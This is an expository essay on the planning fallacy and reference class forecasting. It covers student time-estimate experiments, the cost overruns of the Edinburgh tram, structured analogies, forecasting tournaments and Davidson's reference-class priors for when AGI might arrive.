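The forecasts still contained a lot of information. Their correlation with the actual times was 0.77, so students who expected to take longer usually did. A correlation measures whether forecasts put people in roughly the right order, and it stays the same if every forecast is too short by the same proportion. These students took 64% longer than predicted on average, so someone who knew that figure could have lengthened each forecast by 64% without losing the information in it.

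The second study tested whether the bias also appeared in more ordinary tasks than a thesis, and whether it arose because students wanted to sound efficient. 104 students each named an academic task and another task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they intended to finish within a week. The researchers told some of them that the purpose was to check their accuracy, and told the others only that the study was about student activities. The stated purpose made no difference to the bias. Among the tasks that students eventually finished, the academic ones took 10.7 days instead of the predicted 5.8, and the others took 9.2 days instead of 5.0.

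Many of the academic tasks had outside deadlines, on average 12.9 days away. Students with deadlines expected to finish in 5.9 days on average but took 11.0. Most met their deadlines but finished later than they had predicted. Their finishing times correlated strongly with the deadlines (0.82), while their forecasts correlated only weakly (0.23).

### What people think about while forecasting

In the third study, 78 students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school assignment. The bias was smaller this time. Those who finished took 7.1 days instead of the predicted 6.0, and 43.6% of the whole group finished by the predicted time, close to the half we would expect if the predictions were unbiased median estimates. But the students had said they were 83.5% certain of finishing by then, so they were overconfident.

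The recordings suggest why. Of the thoughts the students expressed, 71% were plans for the assignment or descriptions of how it would go, and only 3% were about possible problems. Another 7% were about past experience, mostly successes, with past problems making up 1% of all the thoughts.

Buehler and colleagues proposed that forecasters think forward through the steps of a plan, and that three things then keep them from using past experience. First, prediction directs attention to the future. Second, similar cases are hard to identify. A student estimating how long an essay will take has to decide whether last term's lab report is similar enough to count.

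The third obstacle is that people explain their delays away. An academic who never finishes the work he takes home on Fridays may blame visits from his in-laws. If they are away this weekend, he may see no reason to expect another delay, although something else will probably come up. In the third study, students gave more temporary and more specific reasons for their own past delays than for a friend's. But the students chose which delays to describe, and may have picked ones that really were unusual.

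People's reports of their thoughts are also incomplete. The students' forecasts had a correlation of 0.87 with their deadlines, although the students seldom mentioned the deadlines aloud. They might also have used their past experience without mentioning it. Students who did mention the past were not significantly more likely to finish on time, but there were so few of them that the study could hardly have detected a difference.

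Other experiments give more direct evidence that planning contributes to the bias. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) reports earlier work in which asking people for a detailed, concrete plan sometimes made their forecasts more optimistic. When Wiese and her co-authors had people plan from the finished task back to the present, they predicted later finishing dates in all four experiments. In the one experiment that also recorded actual finishing times, the forecasts were less biased. Prompting people to think about obstacles has worked in some studies and failed in others, perhaps because people who want to finish soon dismiss the obstacles.

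Wanting to finish soon does seem to matter. *Self-regulation of time* (Brady, Wolters and Yu, 2022) describes two 1997 studies by Buehler and colleagues. In one, people due larger tax refunds predicted less accurately when they would file their returns. Brady and colleagues object that larger refunds may come with more complicated returns. The other study avoids this problem because the researchers offered some students money for finishing a word task early, and those students tended to underestimate how long it would take.

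### When students connected the past to the forecast

In the fourth study, Buehler and colleagues assigned 123 students the same computer tutorial, which took about an hour. Half had one week to complete it and half had two. The computer recorded when each student finished.

The researchers divided the students into three groups. The first only made a forecast. Before making theirs, students in the second group described how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments, and were asked to keep this in mind. The third group did the same, but also worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and wrote a plausible story, based on past experience, in which they finished at that time.

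| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 days | 29.3% |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 days | 38.1% |
| Connected the past to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 days | 60.0% |

Remembering past assignments did little by itself to reduce the bias. Students could report that they usually finished about a day before a deadline and still predict that they would finish this assignment much earlier. When they connected their past experience to the forecast, the bias disappeared, but the forecasts were no more accurate. For example, if two people will each take seven days and both predict five, their average forecast is two days too short. If one instead predicts nine, the average is correct, but each forecast is still wrong by two days.

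It isn't clear that past experience changed the forecasts. Students' forecasts did not correlate significantly with their usual finishing times in any group, and even in the last group only 12.5% mentioned the past when listing their thoughts. Writing a story in which the assignment took longer might have been enough to change the forecasts. The study can't rule this out, because no group wrote such a story without also recalling past experience.

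The students would also have forecast badly if they had relied only on their memory of past assignments. They remembered finishing about 1.3 days before past deadlines. The deadlines for this assignment averaged roughly ten and a half days, so that pattern implies finishing in about nine days, but they took just under seven. In the group that only made a forecast, forecasts based on that pattern would have been too late by more than two days on average, while the students' own forecasts were too early by 1.3 days. Buehler and colleagues don't know why this assignment went faster than the remembered ones. Either the past assignments weren't similar enough to this one, or the students hadn't remembered them accurately.

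### Forecasting other people's work

The fifth study tested whether outsiders forecast differently from the people doing the task. Another 123 students each predicted when one student from the fourth study's forecast-only group would finish. They all knew that student's deadline and own prediction. Some also saw what the student had been thinking while making the prediction, some saw the student's past finishing times, and some saw both.

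The observers predicted 8.5 days on average, and the students doing the work predicted 5.5. The work took an average of 6.8 days, so the students were too optimistic by 1.3 days and the observers too pessimistic by 1.7. The average size of the observers' errors was 2.7 days, compared with 1.8 for the students, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

When observers had a student's past record, about 70% of them mentioned it in their thoughts, compared with 2.4% of the students. But the record explains only a small part of the gap between the two sets of forecasts. Observers who saw the student's thoughts and no record predicted 8.0 days, while those who saw only the record predicted 8.8. Observers were also much more likely than the students to think of things that could go wrong. Buehler and colleagues suggest that this is because a student is working out how to finish, while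 an observer is judging whether to believe the student.

*Planning Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, advises people to ask an experienced outsider how long similar projects took and to accept the answer, however long it sounds. The observers in the fifth study were other students with no special experience, so the study doesn't test this advice directly. But it shows that an outsider can consult the record, avoid the insider's optimism and still be just as wrong by being too pessimistic.

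### Do people know that they run late?

The definition of the planning fallacy requires people to know that similar projects ran late, but the 1994 studies measured this knowledge only indirectly. Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Buehler, asked people directly how their past finishing times had compared with their predictions. The 322 participants in two studies reported finishing, on average, slightly later than predicted. In a later study, one group recalled finishing slightly early. People seem to know much less about their own lateness than the definition suggests.

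In the first two studies, people who had just reported on their past lateness made forecasts that were hardly less optimistic. In another study, Friesdorf asked 240 students whether they already knew about the planning fallacy. About 45% said yes, and their forecasts were no less biased than the others'.

The basic bias appeared again in a study of online workers with work or academic projects, where those who made an ordinary forecast finished 1.29 days later than they had predicted. The evidence for some of the proposed remedies is weaker. *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (Munnich, Ortega and colleagues, 2018) reports a failed attempt to repeat a 2004 experiment in which students overcame the fallacy by listing reasons why they might do poorly in an exam. That failure is evidence against the remedy, but it isn't evidence about whether the fallacy itself is real.

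### Memory and the length of the task

Buehler and colleagues assumed that people know roughly how long past tasks took but fail to use this knowledge. In a rival account, people do use their memories, but those memories are wrong. *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration* (Roy and Christenfeld, 2007) supports this account. It found that people misjudged past and future durations in similar ways, and that they did not underestimate when the task was new to them. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) told people how long a task had really taken them or others, which made their forecasts more accurate in all three experiments.

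Thomas and König (2018), in *Knowledge of Previous Tasks*, got a different result. In their first experiment, students formatting an essay for the first time expected to need 15.6 minutes and took 33.8. A week later, the same students predicted 33.4 minutes for the same task and took 30.1. Students who had instead built a toy castle in the first week still underestimated the essay time by almost half. So experience with the same task helped a great deal. Telling students how long the first task had taken had no effect on the bias, apparently because their own memories were good enough.

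The memory account may still be right for tasks that take minutes, which people rarely time, but it fits the longer assignments in the 1994 studies less well. In the fourth study, students remembered finishing earlier assignments close to their deadlines, then finished the one in the study well ahead of its deadline. Forecasts based on those memories would have been too late, but the students' forecasts were too early.

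The length of a task also affects whether people overestimate or underestimate how long it will take. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, studied tasks lasting 1 to 15 minutes and found that people tended to overestimate the duration of tasks under two minutes and underestimate that of longer ones. Thomas, Newstead and Handley found little underestimation in two laboratory studies, except on a longer task.

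Predictions aren't always biased, even for tasks that take a couple of hours. Brady and colleagues had 210 students predict how long it would take them to do a piece of academic work in one sitting. On average they predicted 126 minutes and took 124. About 47% underestimated, 32% overestimated, and 21% reported taking exactly as long as they predicted. These students timed themselves and were partway through a course unit on time management, which may have made them more careful, or more eager to stick to their estimates.

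Highly practiced professionals can also forecast well. Katt, Tawfik and colleagues (2021), in *The Planning Fallacy in the Orthopedic Operating Room*, compared nine surgeons' forecasts with the recorded times of 759 operations. The surgeons predicted 56.4 minutes for the operation itself and took 55.4. For the patient's whole time in the room, which depends on many other people, they underestimated by about 5%, predicting 78.2 minutes when the actual time was 82.7. The 17.3% given in the paper's abstract is the average size of the errors in both directions.

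The surgeons underestimated room time most, by 13.5%, for procedures longer than two hours. The researchers seem to have sorted the operations by how long they actually took, which makes this weaker evidence about long tasks. An operation with an unexpected complication is more likely to end up in the long group, so that group would show underestimates even if the surgeons had no bias.

Wiese and colleagues separate the time spent working on a task from the date it is finished, which helps make sense of these results. You might correctly estimate that a report will take ten hours to write and still finish it a week late because of meetings, illness and other work. The planning fallacy is mostly about the completion date. The evidence on short tasks therefore limits how widely the fallacy applies, but doesn't explain why the thesis students were three weeks late.

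### Deliberate understatement and low bids

Large public projects can also run late because their promoters lie about how long they will take, which people who study such projects call strategic misrepresentation. A government is more likely to approve a railway if it is told the work will take five years rather than nine. Strategic misrepresentation differs from the planning fallacy because the promoter doesn't believe the forecast, but it produces the same kind of overrun.

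Buehler and colleagues accept that promoters may do this. They studied everyday tasks partly because students have no budget to win. If the students had been giving optimistic forecasts to impress the researchers, those who knew their accuracy would be checked should have been more careful. They weren't. The students also said they were confident in their forecasts. On Kahneman's textbook team, everyone wrote down an estimate privately, with nobody to persuade.

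This doesn't rule out a milder wish to look efficient. In one later experiment, people who made their predictions anonymously showed no optimistic bias. The students in the 1994 studies gave their forecasts to a researcher, so some of their optimism may have been meant to impress. The worst-case dates are harder to explain this way, since a student could have named a very late one without seeming incompetent.

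Overruns can also happen when every forecaster is honest and unbiased. Suppose five firms estimate how long a building will take, and the true answer is 100 weeks. Their errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 20 weeks. If the client always hires the firm with the shortest estimate, that estimate will average about 77 weeks, because the shortest of five draws from a bell curve is typically 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. The building will then take about 30% longer than promised. The same thing happens when a government favours proposed projects that look quick.

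Selection of this kind can't explain the thesis results, because Buehler and colleagues counted every student's forecast, not just the most optimistic ones. It might explain part of the result in their second study, where students picked tasks they intended to finish within a week and may have picked those they were most optimistic about. In the fourth study everyone had the same assignment, and the students who only made a forecast were still too optimistic.

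For large projects, the size of the overruns can't distinguish between these explanations. To detect deliberate understatement, we would need the promoters' private forecasts, which should be more accurate than their published ones if they understated on purpose. To detect selection, we would need the losing bids as well as the winning one, because honest bids should be about right on average when the longer, rejected ones are included.

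## Reference class forecasting and how well it works

A planner can allow for overruns without knowing whether optimism, lying or low bids caused them. If past railways typically cost 40% more than their planners estimated, she can add 40% to her own estimate. Reference class forecasting is a formal procedure for making this correction. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed it from Kahneman and Tversky's ideas for British transport planning in 2003 and 2004. From August 2004, local authorities asking the government for transport funding had to use it.

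### The procedure

The forecaster first chooses a class of similar past projects. Flyvbjerg (2006) says in *From Nobel Prize to project management* that the class should be broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison with the new project. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018) suggest in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* that it include at least 20 to 30 projects.

Next, the forecaster works out how far each project overran its estimate, after removing inflation:

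$$\text{overrun} = \frac{\text{actual cost}}{\text{estimated cost}} - 1$$

Sorting the overruns by size gives a probability distribution. Among the 46 rail projects in Flyvbjerg's original class, half overran by more than 40% and a fifth by more than 57%.

The forecaster then places the new project in this distribution. Unless there is evidence that it differs from the others, she assumes it is as likely as they were to overrun by any given amount. The budget depends on how much risk the funder will accept:

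$$\text{budget}_p = \text{estimate} \times (1 + u_p)$$

Here $u_p$ is the uplift, the overrun that a share $p$ of past projects did not exceed. A funder with many projects might choose $p = 50\%$, because savings on some can pay for overruns on others. A city building its only tram line would want a higher $p$.

| Class | Past projects | Uplift at the 50% level | Uplift at the 80% level |
|---|---|---|---|
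| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% |

Finally, the forecaster may adjust for features of the new project, but only if there is evidence that they matter. Kahneman and Tversky's version of this step moves the forecaster's own guess toward the average of the class:

$$\hat{y} = \bar{y} + r\,(y_0 - \bar{y})$$

In this formula $\bar{y}$ is the class average, $y_0$ is the guess for this project, and $r$ is the correlation between such guesses and the outcomes of past projects. The formula assumes that guesses vary about as much as outcomes do. Suppose similar projects overran by 30% on average, but a manager expects only 10% because she has a good team. If the correlation is 0.2, the forecast should be 26%. The forecast should move further from the class average when people's guesses are more informative, as the thesis students' were.

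### The Edinburgh tram

The engineering firm Arup made the first recorded use of Flyvbjerg's uplifts in October 2004, when it reviewed the plans for Line 2 of a new tram network in Edinburgh. The promoter, a council-owned company called tie, had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup applied the rail uplifts to the base cost and got £357 million at the 50% level and £400 million at the 80% level. Arup thought even these figures might be low, because the uplifts came from projects whose plans were further advanced.

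We can't compare Arup's figures directly with the final cost, because the council later replanned the network in phases. It approved the first phase, from the airport to Newhaven, in December 2007. The line opened in 2014, almost three years late, and ended at York Place, short of Newhaven. The table compares its cost with the 2007 estimate for the whole phase, and with what Flyvbjerg's uplifts would have given if tie had applied them to the base cost.

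| Forecast or outcome | Cost |
|---|---|
| Base estimate | £449 million |
| tie's total, which it thought had a 90% chance of being enough | £498 million |
| Base estimate with the 50% uplift | £629 million |
| Base estimate with the 80% uplift | £705 million |
| Council's reported cost of the shortened line | £777 million |
| Public inquiry's best estimate for the shortened line | £836 million |

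The last figure comes from the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Findings in Fact and Recommendations* and includes compensation to businesses and the cost of extra borrowing. The comparison is rough, because the uplifts are in constant prices while the final costs include inflation. Still, the uplifted forecasts were much closer to the final costs than tie's were. A single project that exceeds the 80% level doesn't discredit the method, since one in five projects should exceed it.

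Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the overrun at 52% in real terms, between the two uplifts. This suggests the method worked, but the result depends on which estimate the overrun is measured from. The reported £777 million is also 52% above the £512 million budget at the end of contract negotiations, which already included £31 million for risk. The same cost is 73% above the base estimate. Neither percentage allows for the missing stretch of line.

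### How tie avoided the uplift

The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Risk and optimism bias* describes how tie came to allow nothing for optimism, even though the 2004 uplifts were available. The company first classified the tram as "standard civil engineering", a class whose projects were three roads. This gave an uplift of 44%, which tie cut to 24% after the people responsible for each risk judged how well they were dealing with it. The company's risk manager told the inquiry that the allowance for the correct class "would just compromise the deliverability of the system". With the 80% rail uplift, the cost in the 2005 plan would have exceeded the available funding.

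By 2007 the allowance for optimism was zero. tie argued that it had already been cautious enough, because its risk allowance had a 90% chance of being sufficient. Flyvbjerg and Budzier checked this against tie's own figures for both phases. The official method was to add 6% of the total cost (£34 million) to the average estimate of the risks (£38.6 million), which gave £72.6 million. tie's allowance, which was supposed to be more cautious, was £51.6 million. The 90% figure also came from a simulation based on the staff's judgments of each risk, so it included any optimism in those judgments.

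tie did look at some past cases. Its business case noted that none of seven earlier light-rail projects had overrun by more than 25%. But if one project in ten overruns by more than some large amount, the chance of seeing no such project in a sample of seven is

$$0.9^7 \approx 0.48$$

With 30 projects the chance is only about 4%. A small class can easily miss the overruns that matter most.

Flyvbjerg told the inquiry that only a documented record, such as a team's history of repeatedly doing better than average, would justify a lower uplift. He had never come across a case where lowering it turned out to be justified.

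### The extension to Newhaven

The council later decided to finish the line and commissioned a reference class forecast from Oxford Global Project, where Budzier prepared it under Flyvbjerg's supervision. *Reference Class Forecast for the for York Place to Newhaven Project* began with 152 light-rail projects around the world. Overruns did not differ significantly by region, length or age, but extensions had overrun less than new lines. The forecasters therefore kept only 89 projects, mostly extensions.

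The median overrun in this class was 17%, and a fifth of the projects overran by more than 57%. The council budgeted £207.3 million against a base cost of £164.1 million, a margin of 26%. About 61% of past projects had stayed within that margin.

Passenger services started on 7 June 2023, about a month before the date the forecast gave at its 50% level. Edinburgh Trams (2023) announced that the project had stayed within the £207.3 million budget. The announcement may have been premature, since City of Edinburgh Council's *Edinburgh Tram York Place to Newhaven Project Delivery* (2024) reported that the main contractor's final account was still unsettled.

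The extension seems to have gone much better than the first line, but that is weak evidence for the forecast. A project with a 61% chance of staying within budget should do so more often than not, and a forecast of 90% would have seemed even more accurate.

The forecast also depended heavily on the choice of class. The older class of 46 rail projects had a median overrun of 40%. With that class, the forecasters would have put the median cost at £230 million and concluded that the budget would probably be too small. They had a statistical reason for preferring extensions, though the difference in cost was only on the edge of significance (p = 0.05). Finding no significant difference between regions also doesn't prove that there is none.

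The forecast ends by listing steps the project had taken to reduce risk, such as moving some of the underground pipes and cables in advance. The forecasters admitted that they couldn't quantify the effect of these steps and didn't adjust their numbers, but they suggested that decision makers might feel more confident because of them. tie had used similar reasoning to justify smaller uplifts.

### How much the correction can help

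Ordinary cost estimates for large transport projects tend to be much too low. In Flyvbjerg's data, costs overran by an average of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. But none of the several hundred forecasts he and his colleagues reviewed was a reference class forecast, so these data can't directly show that such forecasts do better.

They do let us work out roughly how much the correction could help. The rail overruns had a standard deviation of 38.4 percentage points. If the planners' errors averaged 44.7% with that spread, the typical error (the root mean square) was

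$$\sqrt{44.7^2 + 38.4^2} \approx 59$$

percent of the estimate. Adding 44.7% to every estimate removes the average error but leaves the spread, so the typical error falls to about 38%, a reduction of a third. The same calculation gives a reduction of about 17% for roads and 12% for bridges and tunnels. These figures are slightly generous because they correct the projects with their own average. A reference class forecast can remove most of the bias and still be far off for any particular project.

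The correction also relies on the future resembling the past. Flyvbjerg and Budzier compared the 2004 rail class with a larger, newer one and found that the 40% level had fallen while the 80% level had risen. A forecaster using the old figures would have been too pessimistic about the better projects and too optimistic about the worst. According to the LSE blog, the estimate for the main construction work on High Speed 2, a new British railway, rose from £5.75 billion to £10.67 billion by 2020. That 85% increase was well above the 66% maximum uplift for civil engineering in the official guidance.

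Using the forecast to set a budget can also change the outcome. Flyvbjerg accepts that contractors may spend a large reserve because it is there, and recommends contracts that reward them for saving money. Planners who expect officials to add 40% might submit lower estimates. So we can't judge the method only by how many projects stay within their new budgets, because almost any project would stay within a large enough budget.

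### The dispute over the overrun data

Researchers disagree about what causes the overruns. Flyvbjerg argues that if planners were making ordinary technical mistakes, their errors would average about zero and shrink as methods improved. But the average overrun is well above zero, and he found no improvement over 70 years. He concludes that the causes are optimism and deliberate understatement. *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2019) rejects the planning fallacy as an adequate explanation. Choosing the lowest of several honest bids also produces overruns on average, a possibility that Flyvbjerg's argument leaves out.

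The size of an overrun depends on which estimate the final cost is compared with. Suppose a city approves a tram at £100 million, adds two stations, signs a contract for £130 million and pays £143 million. The overrun is 43% against the approved estimate and 10% against the contract. Flyvbjerg measures from the final decision to build, so his figures can include the cost of later changes to the plan. This makes sense for a government deciding whether to approve a project, because its plans will probably change too. But the tram's 43% overrun doesn't show that anyone misjudged the cost of the original plan.

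The forecaster can make this correction without knowing what caused past overruns, but she has to measure the new project from the same stage as the old ones. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that official British guidance had mistakenly applied overruns measured from final business cases to outline business cases, which are prepared earlier, when costs are less certain.

### Personal projects

Friesdorf tested whether the method could help people with their own projects, for which nobody keeps a database. In four studies with a total of 1,425 participants, she asked people to recall similar past projects and use them to predict when they would finish a current one. She asked how much later than expected they had finished the past projects, whereas people in the 1994 experiments reported how close to the deadline they had finished. Her measure is closer to Flyvbjerg's, since an overrun also compares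 the outcome with the forecast.

The procedure made predictions less optimistically biased in three of the four studies. In the last study, people's predictions were also more closely related to their past finishing times when they used the procedure, a sign that they were drawing on the past, which the 1994 experiments had failed to show. Friesdorf calls the method promising but says that her results were not completely consistent. The reference class came from people's memories, so any mistakes in those memories carried over into the forecast.

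### Structured analogies

Sometimes a forecaster can find only a few similar cases, too few to form a distribution. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) argues that people in this position tend to stop at the first analogy that supports what they already think. It gives the example of American officials who approved an oil refinery in Maine partly because the British port of Milford Haven was similar and had a good record. Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a tanker ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

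Green and Armstrong's procedure makes it harder to pick a convenient analogy. An administrator describes the situation to several experts. Each expert lists as many analogies as possible, notes their similarities to and differences from the situation, rates each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and says which outcome it implies. The administrator then derives the forecast by a fixed rule instead of asking the expert for one. In the main test, the rule was to choose the outcome implied by the most similar analogy.

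Experts forecast how eight real conflicts would end, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They chose from three to six possible outcomes for each. Guessing would have been right 28% of the time. Experts were right 32% of the time with unaided judgment and 46% of the time with structured analogies, which did better on seven of the eight conflicts. The exception was the nurses' dispute, where unaided judgment was right 73% of the time and structured analogies 57%. Experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time.

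Eight conflicts is a small sample, and the researchers didn't assign experts to the methods at random. Experts who were asked for analogies but couldn't think of any went into the unaided group. They did slightly better than the rest of that group, so including them didn't make analogies look better. The 60% figure is harder to interpret, because someone with direct experience of a similar conflict may forecast well with any method.

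Other methods can do as well or better. Green and Armstrong mention a test of sales forecasts for two products, in which a structured way of using past cases was no more accurate than an expert buyer. In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, a thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, structured analogies were right 45% of the time and simulated interaction 62%. In a simulated interaction, people play the parties to a conflict, and the decision they reach is the forecast. This method uses the details of the case instead of a record of similar ones, so at least for conflicts, a kind of inside view was more accurate.

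### Forecasting tournaments

The Good Judgment Project tested comparison classes on a much wider range of questions. Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the project, which competed from 2011 to 2015 in tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for about 500 questions on subjects such as elections, wars, treaties and economic figures. Most of the forecasts were about events more than a month but less than a year away.

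The team gave some randomly chosen volunteers less than an hour of training, which included how to look for a comparison class. For example, someone asked whether a president would win re-election might start with how often sitting presidents had won before, then adjust for the current polls. The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, it can be the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Over four years, training improved scores by 6% to 11%, which would lower a score of 0.20 to about 0.18 or 0.19.

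Because the volunteers were assigned at random, this is good evidence that the training helped. But the training also covered other techniques, such as updating on news and reviewing past mistakes, and the experiment didn't separate their effects. The researchers later analysed forecasters' written explanations and found that the best forecasters mentioned comparison classes more often. That supports the use of base rates, but these forecasters may also have been better informed or more careful in other ways.

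### Where the method has a record

The evidence for using past cases is strongest when many finished cases with recorded outcomes closely resemble the new one and the forecast covers a short or medium span. Flyvbjerg's reference classes contain dozens of projects with documented costs, and the projects take years rather than decades. Friesdorf's participants made predictions about personal projects, and most of the tournament questions closed within a year.

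Flyvbjerg expects the method to help most with projects that are new to the people planning them but use familiar technology, such as a city's first tram. He says that choosing a reference class is harder when the technology itself is new, and that a forecast based on past cases may miss an outcome more extreme than any of them.

His classes also contain only completed projects, so a forecaster can use them to estimate how long a successful project takes, but not how likely a project is to succeed. This matters little for a tram that the city is determined to finish, but for Kahneman's textbook project, counting only completed projects would have left out the 40% of teams that gave up.

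Long projects create a similar problem even if nobody gives up. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 collects every project of some kind that started after 2000 and has since finished. None of them can have taken more than 26 years, because any slower ones are still under way. To avoid underestimating how long such projects take, she has to include the unfinished ones and how long each has run so far.

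## How long past breakthroughs took

Nobody has built AGI, so a forecaster who wants a reference class for it has to borrow one from other fields. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried four. Tom Davidson worked at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that also employed Cotra. He asked what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and had heard only how much effort the field was putting in and that it hadn't yet succeeded. His definition of AGI is a little stricter than the usual one, because the programs have to match any human and cost no more than the human would.

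He used each reference class to estimate or bound the first-trial probability, which is the chance, judged before any research began, that the first year of effort would succeed. With his usual settings, a first-trial probability of 1/100 means a 50% chance of success within about 100 years, and 1/300 means the same chance within about 300 years.

| Reference class | First-trial probability for AGI | How informative Davidson judged it |
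|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a research field set out to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Technologies that research fields are trying to build now | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

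Davidson chose a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best estimate. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person's figures could differ from his by a factor of three or more. His shorter summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, says he deliberately included some classes that suggest high probabilities and some that suggest low ones. But he chose these four mainly because he could derive numbers from them. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that a different choice could change the final forecast a great deal.

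### Technologies that a field set out to build

Davidson gave most weight to "ambitious but feasible" technologies that a serious field of science or engineering was explicitly trying to develop. A technology counts as feasible if a large share of experts think it will eventually be possible and a reasonable share think it may take only decades. AGI fits this description well.

The table shows Davidson's examples, with dates from *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to his report. Its DNA entry contains two milestones. Counting them separately gives eleven cases with a median of 75 years and a mean of 78, which matches the figures he reports.

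| What people achieved | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, starting before anyone knew of the strong nuclear force | 1930 | 1945 | 15 |
| Understanding how DNA, RNA and proteins are related | 1927 | 1957 | 30 |
| Most of the classes of antibiotic in use today | 1900 | 1962 | 62 |
| Moon landing and jumbo jet, starting before powered flight | 1900 | 1969 | 69 |
| Three billion internet users, starting from the first general-purpose digital computer | 1945 | 2015 | 70 |
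| Standard model of particle physics | 1895 | 1970 | 75 |
| Electrification of the US and Britain | 1880 | 1960 | 80 |
| Periodic table | 1789 | 1871 | 82 |
| Rapid reading and editing of DNA | 1927 | 2020 | 93 |
| 2.6% of the world's electricity from solar panels | 1881 | 2017 | 136 |
| 80% of US power from steam engines | 1712 | 1860 | 148 |

Some of these entries don't fit the description of the class. In 1895 nobody was trying to produce the standard model, because nobody knew that electrons existed. The count for steam power starts with the first commercial engine, so the 148 years measure how long a working invention took to spread. The entry for solar power is similar.

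The durations also depend heavily on the choice of start and end points. For flight, ending in 1903, when the Wright brothers flew, would give three years instead of 69. Reviewers of the report suggested starting when people first conceived of a technology, which for flight would go back to the ancient Greeks and give well over 2,000 years. For AI, Davidson starts in 1956 and ends only when AI can do nearly all cognitive work for what a human would cost, so the cases that end with widespread use may be better comparisons.

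Taken at face value, an average of 78 years suggests a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. Davidson used 1/50 as his optimistic estimate, for someone who thinks AGI resembles the faster cases. He had several reasons to go lower. AGI may be harder than anything on the list. It may also come as thousands of specialized systems, each needing its own work, and could then take more than a century to cover every human task. Fields may make more progress when they explore freely than when they aim at a goal named in advance. Davidson also cut the estimate by a factor of three because he had picked the examples for having succeeded. His conservative figure of 1/300 gives a 25% chance of AGI within the first 100 years of effort.

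Davidson set the lower limit for the first-trial probability at 1/3000, which would give AGI a 3% chance in its first century. He thought a lower figure would be unreasonable given how much science has achieved in similar periods. He says he would ideally have gathered data on how often fields with ambitious goals succeed. The list he made instead is good evidence that a century is long enough for very large advances, but much weaker evidence about how often they happen.

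### Counting the unfinished projects

Davidson's list contains only successes, just as Flyvbjerg's classes contain only completed projects, and simple arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose ten research fields each set out to build something. Five finish, after an average of 40 years. The other five are still working after 60. A forecaster who looks only at finished projects will conclude that such things take 40 years. But the ten fields have put in

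$$5 \times 40 + 5 \times 60 = 500$$

years of effort between them and have five successes to show for it, or one per 100 years. The yearly chance of success is therefore 1 in 100, not 1 in 40.

This calculation assumes that every project has the same chance of success in every year. If so, about 45% of projects should finish within 60 years, close to the observed five out of ten. But the five unfinished projects may be impossible, in which case the 100-year estimate is far too short for them and too long for the others. The forecaster also needs to know about every project. If researchers abandoned two more projects after 50 years each and nobody remembers them, the true total is 600 years and the yearly chance is 1 in 120.

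Davidson's cut by a factor of three is equivalent to assuming two comparable failures for every success. His eleven cases add up to 860 years, or about 78 years each. Tripling the average effort per success would require another 1,720 years of unsuccessful effort that he left out, or about 22 failed projects of average length. He chose the factor by judgment, without counting failures. Someone who thinks that ambitious research fails nine times in ten would cut the estimate by a factor of ten.

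Davidson gives two reasons for not cutting it further. First, only years of sustained effort by a serious field count as trials, and researchers tend to abandon hopeless projects, so a long effort is a sign of promise. Second, experts consider AGI feasible, which they wouldn't have said about many of the projects that failed. Both points are reasonable, but a list of projects that experts once considered feasible and that nobody has finished would make them more convincing.

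### Technologies now being attempted

Davidson checked his method against other technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020. If AGI deserves a certain probability because a serious field is working on it, then so do other ambitious technologies that serious fields are working on. The sum of those probabilities shouldn't imply far more breakthroughs in the next decade than in recent decades.

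He assumed that fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies, and he expected fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in ten years. That makes 100 chances, one per technology per year, so each has a probability below 1/200. He sets a higher limit of 1/100 on the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year, because his method lowers the yearly chance as failed years accumulate. A chance that starts at 1/100 falls to 1/200 after a century without success. If he expected fewer than 0.25 technologies per decade, the limit on the first-trial probability would be 1/300.

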